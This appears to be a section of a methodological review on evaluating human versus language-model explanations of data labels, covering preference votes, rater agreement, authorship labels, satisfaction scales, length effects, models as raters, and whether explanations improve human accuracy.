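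Votes can show which source people generally prefer even when raters agree on individual items little more than they would by chance. When the filter picked GPT-3's drafts for ECQA, GPT-3 won 70.1 percent of the votes, yet alpha was only 0.05. If the three possible answers are treated as unordered categories, two raters would have agreed about 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent by chance. GPT-3 clearly won overall, but votes with so little agreement aren't a reliable guide to which explanation is better for a particular item.

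### When agreement and an expert's choice diverge

High agreement doesn't prove good judgement either, since people can share a mistake. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Quality* with qualitative coding, in which researchers tag passages of text with themes from a fixed list. They judged codes, not explanations, but the method would work for explanations too.

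Three trained people and five language models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, choosing from 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that two coders both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Pairs of people averaged 0.52 and pairs of a person and a model averaged 0.30, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

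An education researcher with teaching experience then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. In 555 of the comparisons, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher had a preference in 515 of these and chose the human set 51.5 percent of the time and the model's set 48.5 percent, a difference well within the range of chance.

The models varied widely around that average. The table shows how often each one beat the human coders when the expert had a preference.

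| Model | Wins against people | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 48.6 to 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% | 47.7 to 67.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 39.2 to 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 30.3 to 49.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 27.9 to 47.4 |

If Liu and colleagues had tested only the top two models, the models would have won 58 percent of the comparisons, and with only the bottom two, 39 percent. An average over several models therefore reflects which models the researchers included more than it reflects AI in general. The individual results are also less certain than they look. Those for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 are significant when tested separately, but neither remains significant after the usual correction for running five tests.

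The researchers also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength so that

probability that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest strength, 0.351, and the best human coder had 0.288. These values imply that the model would win 51.6 percent of comparisons between the two, which is practically a tie. Against GPT-4o, at −0.524, Claude Opus 4.8 would win 70.6 percent. This method is useful for a project with several prompts or models, because it can rank them all even if raters don't compare every pair equally often.

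On some codes, the expert sided with the models against a human consensus. People agreed fairly well about when to use "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills (a Jaccard index of 0.48). When only one of the two sets contained this code, the expert endorsed it 61 percent of the time if a model had added it and 30 percent if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an idea of the code. The expert favored the human coders on "Tiered Scaffolding", or adapting support to pupils' levels, endorsing 86 percent of their uses and 27 percent of the models'.

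These figures for single codes are tentative. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and the expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could win or lose because of the others in its set. The experiment also used only one expert, who may have interpreted the codes more broadly than other experts would accept. It shows that agreement and an expert's judgement can differ, but it doesn't show which was right.

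Two of its checks are worth copying. The researchers tested for position bias and found that the expert chose the set shown first in 47.8 percent of decisive cases, close to the 50 percent expected without bias. They also included 85 comparisons between two human coders, which show how often one person's work beats another's. A project comparing explanations could do the same with two human writers. If one writer beats the other 60 percent of the time, a model that beats the weaker writer just as often isn't necessarily better than people.

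### Telling readers who wrote the text

Readers still guess who wrote a text when authorship is hidden. Miletić and Falk interviewed five of their raters, and most had a tentative view about which text involved a model. Such guesses are usually poor. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers recognised model-written feedback 36 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance, and they tended to think that longer messages came from experts.

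In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested how knowing the source of a text affects readers. They recruited 69 people, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. For each of three machine-learning papers, participants saw three abstracts: the original, one that Llama 3.1 8B had written from the paper, and the original as edited by Llama. About half the participants knew which was which, and the others had to guess.

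Readers who knew chose the edited version 55 percent of the time, while those who didn't know had no clear preference. The edited version received 45 percent of all choices, which implies that uninformed readers chose it about 34 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random choice among three texts. Only 35 of the 98 guesses were right.

So the label seems to have created a preference that the text alone did not. "Written by a person and edited by a model" may have suggested the strengths of both, especially to these readers, who had all used language models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers similarly rated online comments labelled as AI-written lower than those labelled as written by a person with AI help.

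Disclosure also raised trust in all three versions. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust rose from 0.38 to 0.78 for the original abstracts, from 0.28 to 0.83 for the edited ones, and only slightly for those written entirely by the model. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that openness itself builds trust. But the uninformed readers had also been asked to judge whether a model was involved, which may have made them suspicious, and their comments show that they were searching for signs of one. A third group, with neither labels nor a guessing task, would have shown how readers normally react. For the same reason, a project that wants to know what its raters guessed should ask only after they have finished voting.

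In most other studies, an AI label lowers people's opinion of a text. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that people preferred a model's answers until they learned where the answers came from, and Meincke and colleagues saw a similar shift towards human advice. In *Human or machine?*, translations averaged 12.35 points out of 15 when labelled as AI work and 13.67 when labelled as human work. A human label can also affect readers' judgments. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) quotes a reader who rated an author highly because the report was written without AI.

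Labeling a text as AI-written only works if readers notice the label. According to *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, most readers practically ignored the statement that AI had written a text.

The best way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label is to vary both, so that some readers see human text labelled as AI and some see model text labelled as human. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used this design with 500 people. Readers rated the model's texts higher for quality than the human ones (4.05 against 3.46), whichever label they carried. But they rated advice higher for emotional empathy when it was labelled as human (3.41) than when it was labelled as AI (3.08). The effect of disclosure can therefore depend on the question raters answer.

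There seems to be no published experiment that randomly marks explanations of data labels as human-written or AI-written. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short explanations of why a post is misleading and other users rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 notes, all openly marked as AI-written, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Users rated each note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Among politically moderate users, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones, which averaged about 0.79. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes.

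This shows that people can prefer a model's explanations even when they are visibly labeled as AI-written, but the label's effect can't be measured because every AI note had one. The comparison was also less controlled than a side-by-side test. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first, and what a user learned from an earlier note might have affected how they judged a later one. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes still scored higher on the platform's helpfulness measure (0.21 versus 0.18).

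The study also shows that clustering matters in very large samples. Li and Bakker had 108,169 ratings of fewer than 3,000 notes. When their model accounted for correlation among ratings of the same note, rather than the same post, the standard error of the AI advantage more than doubled, from 0.004 to 0.009.

For most projects, the main comparison should be blind, because the aim is to judge the text. If the explanations will later appear with an AI label, a separate group of raters should also see the same pairs with the true authorship shown. The difference between the two groups' choices shows how much the label is likely to change readers' preferences.

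### What a win supports

A win means that these readers liked the explanation more than that baseline, but they may not have believed it was correct. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared explanations of what an automated agent would do next. In later interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said they had liked it at least as much as the alternative, arguing that it could have been valid for an agent with a different strategy.

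Readers may also reward signs of quality without checking them. Zhou and colleagues report that the models often cited reputable sources, which made their articles seem professional and well supported even when the citations were wrong or the sources did not exist. They did not check the articles' facts, and they say their results show only how appealing the writing was.

A report of a win or loss should therefore name the prompt, the baseline and the raters as well as the model. For e-SNLI, it could read: "Eight crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanations, drafted from researchers' examples, with crowd-written ones for 250 items. They chose GPT-3's in 40.7 percent of votes and the human ones in 49.6 percent, with 9.7 percent ties." Neither this result nor a win for GPT-3 would show whether people or language models explain inference labels better.

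## Rating scales and satisfaction scores

Readers can score each explanation on a scale, usually without seeing another beside it, instead of choosing between two. Ratings can therefore show that human and machine explanations are both bad. If readers score clarity, truth and other qualities separately, the ratings can also show in what way the explanations are bad.

Ratings and choices can produce different rankings of the same texts. Suppose five readers score explanations A and B out of 5. Three give A a 4 and B a 3, and the other two give A a 1 and B a 4. A wins three of the five comparisons, but its average is 2.8 and B's is 3.4. The average reflects how strongly each reader prefers one text, which a count of choices leaves out, but it can obscure which text most readers preferred.

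This seems to have happened with e-SNLI. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons, GPT-3 trailed the human writers by only about nine points when its prompt contained the researchers' examples. But when raters judged whether single explanations were acceptable, the human ones averaged 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and GPT-3's 0.0. That means 85 percent of votes on the human explanations were "yes", compared with 50 percent for GPT-3's.

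Raters scored the two sources in separate runs, so a stricter group may account for some of that gap. People use scales differently, and some never give the top score. It is safer to have the same people rate both sources and to compare each person's scores for one source with their scores for the other.

### How researchers measure satisfaction

The best-known questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand a system well enough. The scale has seven statements, and users answer each on five points from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Three of them, with "tool" standing for whatever system the users have tried, are:

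- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works seems complete."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals."

Users answer after they have worked with the system. To judge an explanation without a user, independent researchers answer yes or no to a checklist of very similar statements.

Both questionnaires ask about a system, so an annotation project has to reword them, for example as "This explanation of why the item has its label has enough detail." The reworded scale is new, so it needs its own checks. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the scale, separates reliability from validity. A scale is reliable if people answer its questions consistently, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. (Cronbach's alpha measures whether a person's answers to several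 questions go together, while Krippendorff's alpha measures whether different people agree.) A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which a high Cronbach's alpha can't show.

Other questionnaires aren't obviously better. The ten-item System Causability Scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024).

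The main difficulty is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Measures for explainable AI* warns of this, and Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested it with 189 people who practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, one group read explanations of how the best age depends on the person's circumstances. Another read "placebic" explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained no new information, and a third got no explanation.

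People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones, although those who read the informative ones did better on a later test. With only 63 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference in satisfaction of up to about half a standard deviation. Even so, a satisfaction score is best treated as a measure of how readers feel about a text, which matters if they have to read thousands.

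### Questions that ask one thing

If a question asks two things at once, nobody can tell which one the answer refers to. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, people rated whether a film recommendation "is of high quality and fits my taste". Someone who thinks a recommended western is excellent but dislikes westerns has no good answer. The question "Is the explanation clear and convincing?" has the same fault.

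The name of a scale can mislead too. In one study below, "informativeness" means how relevant an explanation is to the label. In another, "factuality" means that the explanation matches the post it explains, so a false claim copied from the post would still count as factual. Scores from different studies are comparable only if raters were asked the same questions, whatever the scales were called.

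Wiegreffe and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often combined several qualities under "informativeness", so they split it up. Their raters first saw the explanation alone and said how factual it was and whether it was grammatical. They could also answer that they needed more information to judge the facts, which counted against the explanation's generality. Then the item and its label appeared, and raters answered up to three more questions:

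- Does the explanation add facts or reasoning that the question and answer lack?
- If so, is the new material relevant to justifying the answer?
- If so, is there too little of it, enough or too much?

A seventh score, for overall acceptability, came from a separate run. The researchers tried three or four versions of the questions to get the highest agreement they could. Hiding the item at first is a good idea, because a rater who already knows the label may accept a doubtful claim that supports it.

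The wording still needs adapting. "Relevant to justifying the answer" is vague, and the researchers left raters to interpret it. For a labelling project, "Does this give a reason to choose this label over the others?" is more precise, provided raters can see the other labels. Asking a few people in a pilot to say in their own words what each question means also helps.

### How models and people have scored

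ChatGPT had a modest lead over human writers in early comparisons. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared ChatGPT's and human-written explanations of why tweets were implicitly hateful, meaning hateful without saying so openly. Crowdworkers rated explanations of 100 tweets on a scale from 1 to 7, with three ratings each. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, but their informativeness ratings did not differ significantly.

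The human texts were a poor baseline for clarity because their writers had been stating what each tweet implied. One reads, in full, "non-white people are enemies". That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain how the tweet conveys that message. ChatGPT was also at a disadvantage because it had classified the tweets itself and had failed to call about a fifth of the larger set hateful. If the 100 tweets were typical of that set, some of its explanations contradicted the hateful label, which would have lowered its informativeness score.

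ChatGPT's explanations also did slightly better than human ones in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023). The task was to rate how the writers of Reddit posts about COVID-19 saw their situations, such as whether they blamed other people, and to explain each rating. Two trained linguistics students wrote most of the human explanations. Crowdworkers then scored 108 human explanations and 65 of ChatGPT's without knowing the source. The table converts their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

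| Question | ChatGPT | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the post ("factuality") | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Addresses the question asked | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Justifies the rating | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gives useful insight | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The researchers included only cases in which ChatGPT and two other models had come within one point of a human rating. This avoids marking down an explanation because its rating was wrong, but it also favours cases that are easy for models. The students also worked fast, spending about 30 minutes on a post with 24 questions, or 75 seconds per rating and explanation, including reading time.

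*Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025), a thesis from Radboud University, found no significant difference in trust or distrust between explanations written by people and those written by a language model. Its 211 participants saw explanations of whether a tweet was about a disaster. These explanations were only sets of words taken from the tweets, so writing style could give almost no advantage to either source. The result suggests that people and models pick similarly convincing words, though a study with about 105 people per group would often miss differences smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

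Wiegreffe and colleagues provide the most detailed ratings, with seven scores that each run from −1 to 1. For the amount of information, 0 is best, and a negative score means the explanation gives too little.

| Score | GPT-3, commonsense | ECQA | CoS-E | GPT-3, inference | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
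| Grammar | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Support for the label | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Raters scored GPT-3's explanations higher than the human-written ones in both ECQA and e-SNLI for grammar and generality, but lower for new information and support for the label. They found GPT-3's explanations more acceptable overall than ECQA's but less acceptable than e-SNLI's. An overall score can therefore be higher for either the model or the human explanations, even when the human ones are more informative.

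The order of the questions inflates GPT-3's support score. For commonsense questions, raters skipped the support question if they saw no new information in the explanation, so GPT-3's average of 0.5 covers only 217 of its 250 explanations. Giving the other 33 a score of −1 would lower the average to about 0.3. ECQA's average would stay at about 0.7, since only three of its explanations lack a support score. A project that lets raters skip questions should report how many explanations each average leaves out.

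### Length and fluency

ChatGPT's explanations in the emotion study averaged 58.0 tokens, compared with 28.9 for the human ones. Zhan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may lead because its explanations are longer and tend to reuse the post's words.

One of the five kinds of explanation that people rated could account for much of the recommender study's correlation of 0.458 between length and ratings. These explanations were very short, at about 28 words, and averaged 3.12 out of 5, while the other four kinds averaged between 3.49 and 3.63. They came from a prompt with less information, so they may have scored badly because of their content rather than their length.

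To test whether a model's lead survives control for length, a project can have the same people rate a draft and a human explanation for each item and then fit a line through the results:

lead = a + b × log₂(draft's length / human explanation's length)

The draft's lead, meaning its rating minus the human explanation's rating, can be modeled as a + b × log₂(draft length / human explanation length). Here a is the expected lead when the two are equally long, and b is the change in the lead each time the length ratio doubles. Suppose drafts lead by 0.30 points on average and are typically twice as long. If b is 0.25, then a is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so 0.25 points of the lead are associated with the drafts' greater length. A bootstrap over items gives the margin of error for a.

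In the emotion study, ChatGPT's explanations were almost exactly twice as long as the human ones and scored 0.13 higher on usefulness. Length could account for that entire lead if doubling it raised the score by 0.13. The averages aren't enough to tell whether it did, but Zhan and colleagues have released their ratings, so other researchers could check.

This calculation has two weaknesses. If every draft is longer than its human counterpart, there are no pairs of equal length, and *a* is only a guess about them. A good explanation may also be longer because it rules out the other labels, in which case controlling for length underrates it.

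Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content by shortening the machine drafts to the human length, padding the human explanations with words that add nothing, and having new raters score all the versions. If padding raises the scores, raters are rewarding length itself. If padding has no effect and shortening lowers the scores, the cuts probably removed something that raters valued.

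Evidence about fluency is less direct. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how six qualities of explanations correlated with acceptability. Grammar had the highest correlation (0.31), followed by generality (0.25), support for the label (0.22), factual accuracy (0.17), the right amount of information (0.16) and new information (0.05).

These figures combine all five sets of explanations, so part of the grammar result probably reflects CoS-E, which was both ungrammatical and unacceptable. Even ignoring this, a correlation of 0.31 means grammar accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in acceptability. The result for new information is more worrying. An explanation that adds nothing to the question and answer can't explain anything, yet raters hardly marked explanations down for this.

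In the recommender study, texts that were harder to read got higher ratings, so fluent writing doesn't have to be simple to score well. People gave their highest average ratings to explanations by a model that didn't know the user's tastes or how the recommender worked and therefore had to invent its reasons. A project can measure the effect of fluency by having an editor correct only the language of some human explanations and comparing ratings of the original and edited versions.

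### One impression behind every score

People who like a text tend to rate it highly on every scale, which psychologists call a halo effect. If one set of explanations gets higher ratings than another on six scales, all six results may therefore reflect the same general preference.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two ways of explaining why a product review looked fake. One was a short list of reasons written by a language model, and the other highlighted words in the review. They preferred the written reasons on all six qualities: satisfaction, understandability, trust, support for decisions, persuasiveness and mental effort.

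The researchers then checked whether the answers measured six different things. After allowing for noise in the individual questions, satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, and trust and support for decisions had one of 0.96. Naveed and colleagues conclude that their questions didn't separate these qualities well and suggest a halo effect. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other qualities, at between 0.21 and 0.35. Effort may be a different kind of judgement, but the scoring could also have lowered the correlations. A high score was bad for effort and good for the other qualities, so anyone who ticked the same end of every scale would have given contradictory answers.

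All six scales passed the usual reliability checks, with Cronbach's alphas between 0.71 and 0.88. A halo effect makes answers more consistent, so it can raise alpha while making the scores less informative.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), satisfaction similarly rose with ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. The complexity scale, however, ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and satisfied people gave scores near the middle. Scales with the best answer in the middle are useful because people can't express general approval by choosing the highest number.

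Another remedy is to have different people answer different questions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when they collected acceptability in a separate run. This separation and the noise in single votes may partly explain why their correlations were so much lower than those of Naveed and colleagues. A project can also include explanations with exactly one known fault. If raters score a true but ungrammatical explanation low on truth, their truth scores partly measure grammar.

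### When raters disagree

In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first hired crowdworkers with excellent records to rate explanations for informativeness and clarity on seven-point scales, but agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.139. They then trained graduate students with examples of low, moderate and high quality, and kept those who got at least nine of ten test questions right. With these students as raters, alpha rose to 0.721.

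Averaging more ratings can make up for noisy raters. If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With alpha as a rough estimate of r, three crowdworkers would reach 0.33, and it would take 16 to match one trained student. The students cost 50 cents per explanation, while 16 crowdworkers would cost $4 at the 25 cents that Wiegreffe and colleagues paid for a set of ratings. Training is therefore a much cheaper way to get a definition applied consistently. But in a study of what ordinary readers like, training may replace their opinions with the researchers'.

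As with side-by-side votes, averages can be meaningful even when raters agree little on single explanations. Agreement (alpha) on whether explanations added new information was 0.00 for ECQA's and −0.14 for e-SNLI's, and agreement on whether they supported the label was 0.03 and −0.12. GPT-3 averaged lower than people on both qualities, and that difference may be real, but the individual scores don't reliably show which explanations need rewriting. Alpha can also be low because raters give almost every explanation the same score. It was −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's commonsense explanations, almost all of which the raters found grammatical.

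### Predicting preferences from attributes

Some researchers rate separate qualities of texts to work out why people prefer one to another. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) took answers to maths and logic questions from two datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. They scored each answer on twelve attributes, including correctness, completeness, plausibility, conciseness and repetition. They then trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, to predict people's choices from these scores.

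To find out which attributes mattered, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the attributes behind it. Suppose the program gives an answer a 50 percent chance of winning before it has any scores. A high score for correctness alone raises this to 70 percent, a high score for plausibility alone raises it to 65, and both together raise it to 75. Correctness adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after plausibility, so its share is the average, 15. Plausibility's share is the average of 15 and 5, which is 10.

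Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. The correctness scores came from three language models and, for a random sample, from the paper's three lead authors. A model may well score an answer as correct because it sounds convincing, so the result could mean only that people and models favour the same convincing answers, rather than that people reward truth. A halo effect would add to the problem, because SHAP splits the credit between attributes with correlated scores, even if only one of them matters.

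The results also changed with the judge. On one collection, high informativeness made an answer less likely to win when GPT-4o or OLMo supplied the scores, but more likely when Gemini or the authors did. Only three authors supplied scores, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study should measure agreement. A project that copies this method should check correctness against known answers and have trained raters who don't know which text won score the other attributes.

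The findings may not apply to explanations of labels. Maths answers can be plainly wrong, whereas in most labelling studies everyone already has the reference label. The collections also contain only chatbot answers, so they can't be used to learn why people prefer a model's text to a person's.

### Models as raters

Language models are much cheaper raters than people. In their 2024 study, Huang and colleagues paid $2 for ChatGPT's ratings of 300 explanations and $450 for students' ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and the question.

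ChatGPT seemed to do best when the researchers reduced the scale to "low" and "high". Its F1 for the hate-speech explanations was 0.97 on informativeness and 0.95 on clarity. But the students had rated nearly all of these explanations highly, so calling them all "high" would have scored 0.96 on both. On e-SNLI, where quality varied more, ChatGPT scored 0.88 and 0.85, well above the 0.60 and 0.67 for always giving the most common answer. On the full seven-point scale, its F1 fell to between 0.36 and 0.58. A model's agreement with people should therefore be compared with the agreement from always giving the same score.

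The recommender study compared 14 newer models with its 216 participants. The models' average scores were close to people's for four of the five kinds of explanation, and both scored the same kind lowest. People scored explanations with invented reasons highest, while the models scored those based on the films a user had watched highest. Larger models' scores matched people's better than smaller models' did. The models' scores also varied less than people's, so a project that relies on them may underestimate how much its readers disagree.

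More seriously, explanations can mislead the models that judge them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then repeated the test with a plausible explanation attached. The table shows the average percentage of answers the models rejected.

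| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

An ordinary justification did as much harm as an argument written to persuade. The models rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, which suggests that explanations made them more lenient without making them better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures these two effects separately:

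discriminability = z(W) − z(R)

strictness = (z(W) + z(R)) / 2

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Using the averages above, a plain justification lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84 but hardly changes discriminability (0.54 and 0.61). Cai and colleagues calculated these values for each model and found the same pattern in most.

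Explanations lowered the open models' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points on average, but two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Empty explanations didn't make the models more lenient, although people in the pension experiment found such explanations satisfying. Warning the models to be careful or having them solve the question first gave limited and inconsistent protection.

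The damage barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3 percent to about 56.6, because accepting more right answers largely offset accepting more wrong ones. If 95 percent of the answers had been right, the same rejection rates would have raised accuracy from 75 to about 84 percent. A project that uses a model as a rater should therefore test it on explanations of both right and wrong labels and report the share it rejects in each group.

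## Testing whether explanations help people get the answer right

The most direct test of an explanation is how much more accurate people are on a task with it than without it.

In a small test in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. These results are encouraging, but such averages depend on how often the explanations were right, and extra confidence does harm when the answer is wrong.

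People can be tested on answering the item itself, answering new items that require the same knowledge, finding errors, or predicting what a model will do. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another, so a project should choose the task closest to what its annotators or readers will do.

### Answering the same question again

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers answer each question, then read a model's explanation and answer again. They used the majority answer each time. Some questions came from StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer depends on several facts (could Al Capone have read works from the Harlem Renaissance?). The rest came from OBQA, a multiple-choice science test. The researchers avoided inference pairs and CommonsenseQA because people were already better at those than the models, so they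 had little to learn from the explanations.

GPT-3 and two versions of T5 explained their own answers. The table shows how the researchers defined usefulness and what percentage of all explanations fell into each category.

| First answer | Second answer | Category | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Right | Right | Unsure | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | Not useful | 35.0 | 54.9 |

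Only about one explanation in six turned a wrong answer into a right one. Joshi and colleagues add that many of the others misled people, but it's unclear how many, because the "not useful" category includes both questions that people got wrong before and after reading the explanation and questions where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The effect of the explanations on accuracy depends on how people first answered the "not useful" questions. On StrategyQA, 65.0 percent of the second answers were right. The explanations raised accuracy by 17.8 points if people first got all of the "not useful" questions wrong, and lowered it by 17.2 points if they first got all of them right. Reporting all four combinations of first and second answers would show the actual change without any extra annotation. A few people should also answer twice without an explanation, because anyone who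 changes a wrong yes-or-no answer will get it right, whether or not an explanation helped.

Simpler measures were poor substitutes for the human test. On StrategyQA, an explanation's similarity to the human-written one was almost unrelated to its usefulness (Theil's U of 0.041, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The figure for the correctness of the model's own answer was also low (0.035). Correctness could still matter, though, because Theil's U stays low even for sizeable effects. For example, it could easily be below 0.1 if 20 percent of the explanations for right answers and 55 percent of those for wrong answers were "not useful".

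The researchers also had people judge the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties. No single property or pair predicted usefulness well. When the researchers considered all eight together, six were associated with usefulness: being grammatical, factually valid, informative and concise, favouring one answer over the other, and giving the answer away. The other two, supporting the model's own answer and containing no irrelevant made-up details, were not. The combined effect was small. The reported rise of 0.139 in the log odds would increase an 18 percent chance of being useful to about 20 percent.

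### Answering new questions

An explanation that merely gives away the answer can help people with the original question, but it is less likely to help them with a new one. Joshi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write variants of each StrategyQA question and had people check the variants. Some rephrased the question, some reversed its answer, and some needed similar reasoning about something else.

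One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland. The answer is yes, since the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85. The reversed question is whether the Kremlin is bigger. Readers who learned the two areas can answer both questions, but those who learned only "yes" will get the second one wrong.

People did better on the variants after reading explanations from the "useful" category, and often did worse after reading "not useful" ones. Human-written explanations helped most. Part of this pattern comes from the design, since a rephrased question is nearly the same as the original. The variants that use similar reasoning are better evidence, and on those the "useful" explanations also helped more than the "unsure" ones.

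The researchers then replaced the people with small language models to get an automatic score, GEN-U. A model answers each variant with and without the original explanation, and the variant scores

- −1 if the answer with the explanation is wrong,
- 0 if the answer is right both with and without it,
- 1 if the answer is right only with it.

GEN-U is the most common of these scores across a question's variants. Its correlation with human usefulness was 0.227, which is low but well above those of the other automatic measures.

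Joshi and colleagues used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-large further. People then found 17.0 percent of the model's explanations useful, up from 15.1, and 40.2 percent not useful, down from 44.1. The model's accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.1 percent. The test had only about 458 questions, so the gains in usefulness amount to roughly 9 and 18 questions, and chance could produce differences of that size. GEN-U may be worth rebuilding with a current model to screen drafts, but this experiment doesn't justify using it in place of people.

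### Explanations against search results

A comparison group that doesn't see the explanations can still get other help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages from Wikipedia. The study divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive, half of which were true.

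The table shows the percentage of correct judgements when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation of the claim reached the right verdict and when it reached the wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and show what the percentage would be if ChatGPT were right on half of the claims or on 95 percent.

| Help shown | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Right on 50% | Right on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
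| None | 61 | 49 | 55.0 | 60.4 |
| Ten passages | 79 | 54 | 66.5 | 77.8 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 | 65.0 | 84.8 |

Overall accuracy was 74 percent with explanations, 73 percent with passages and 59 percent with no help. ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, so people would have scored higher by copying it every time. Checking a claim took about one minute with explanations and two and a half with passages. A project that looked only at these averages would choose explanations and would not notice that people did worse than chance when the explanation was wrong.

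Under the break-even rule for assisted labelling, showing people the explanations is better than giving them no help if the model is right on more than 35 percent of claims, and better than showing them the passages if it is right on more than 70 percent. These thresholds assume that the way people respond to right explanations and to wrong ones doesn't change with how often they see each kind, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

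When people reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7 percent of the time) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a burial in New York false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Current models contradict themselves less often. Their explanations are more often right, but the wrong ones are probably harder to catch, so the 35 percent in the table may be too optimistic for these models.

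Showing people arguments for both sides helped them avoid ChatGPT's mistakes but made them less accurate when it was right. Based on these results, showing both sides is better only if ChatGPT is right on less than 60 percent of items.

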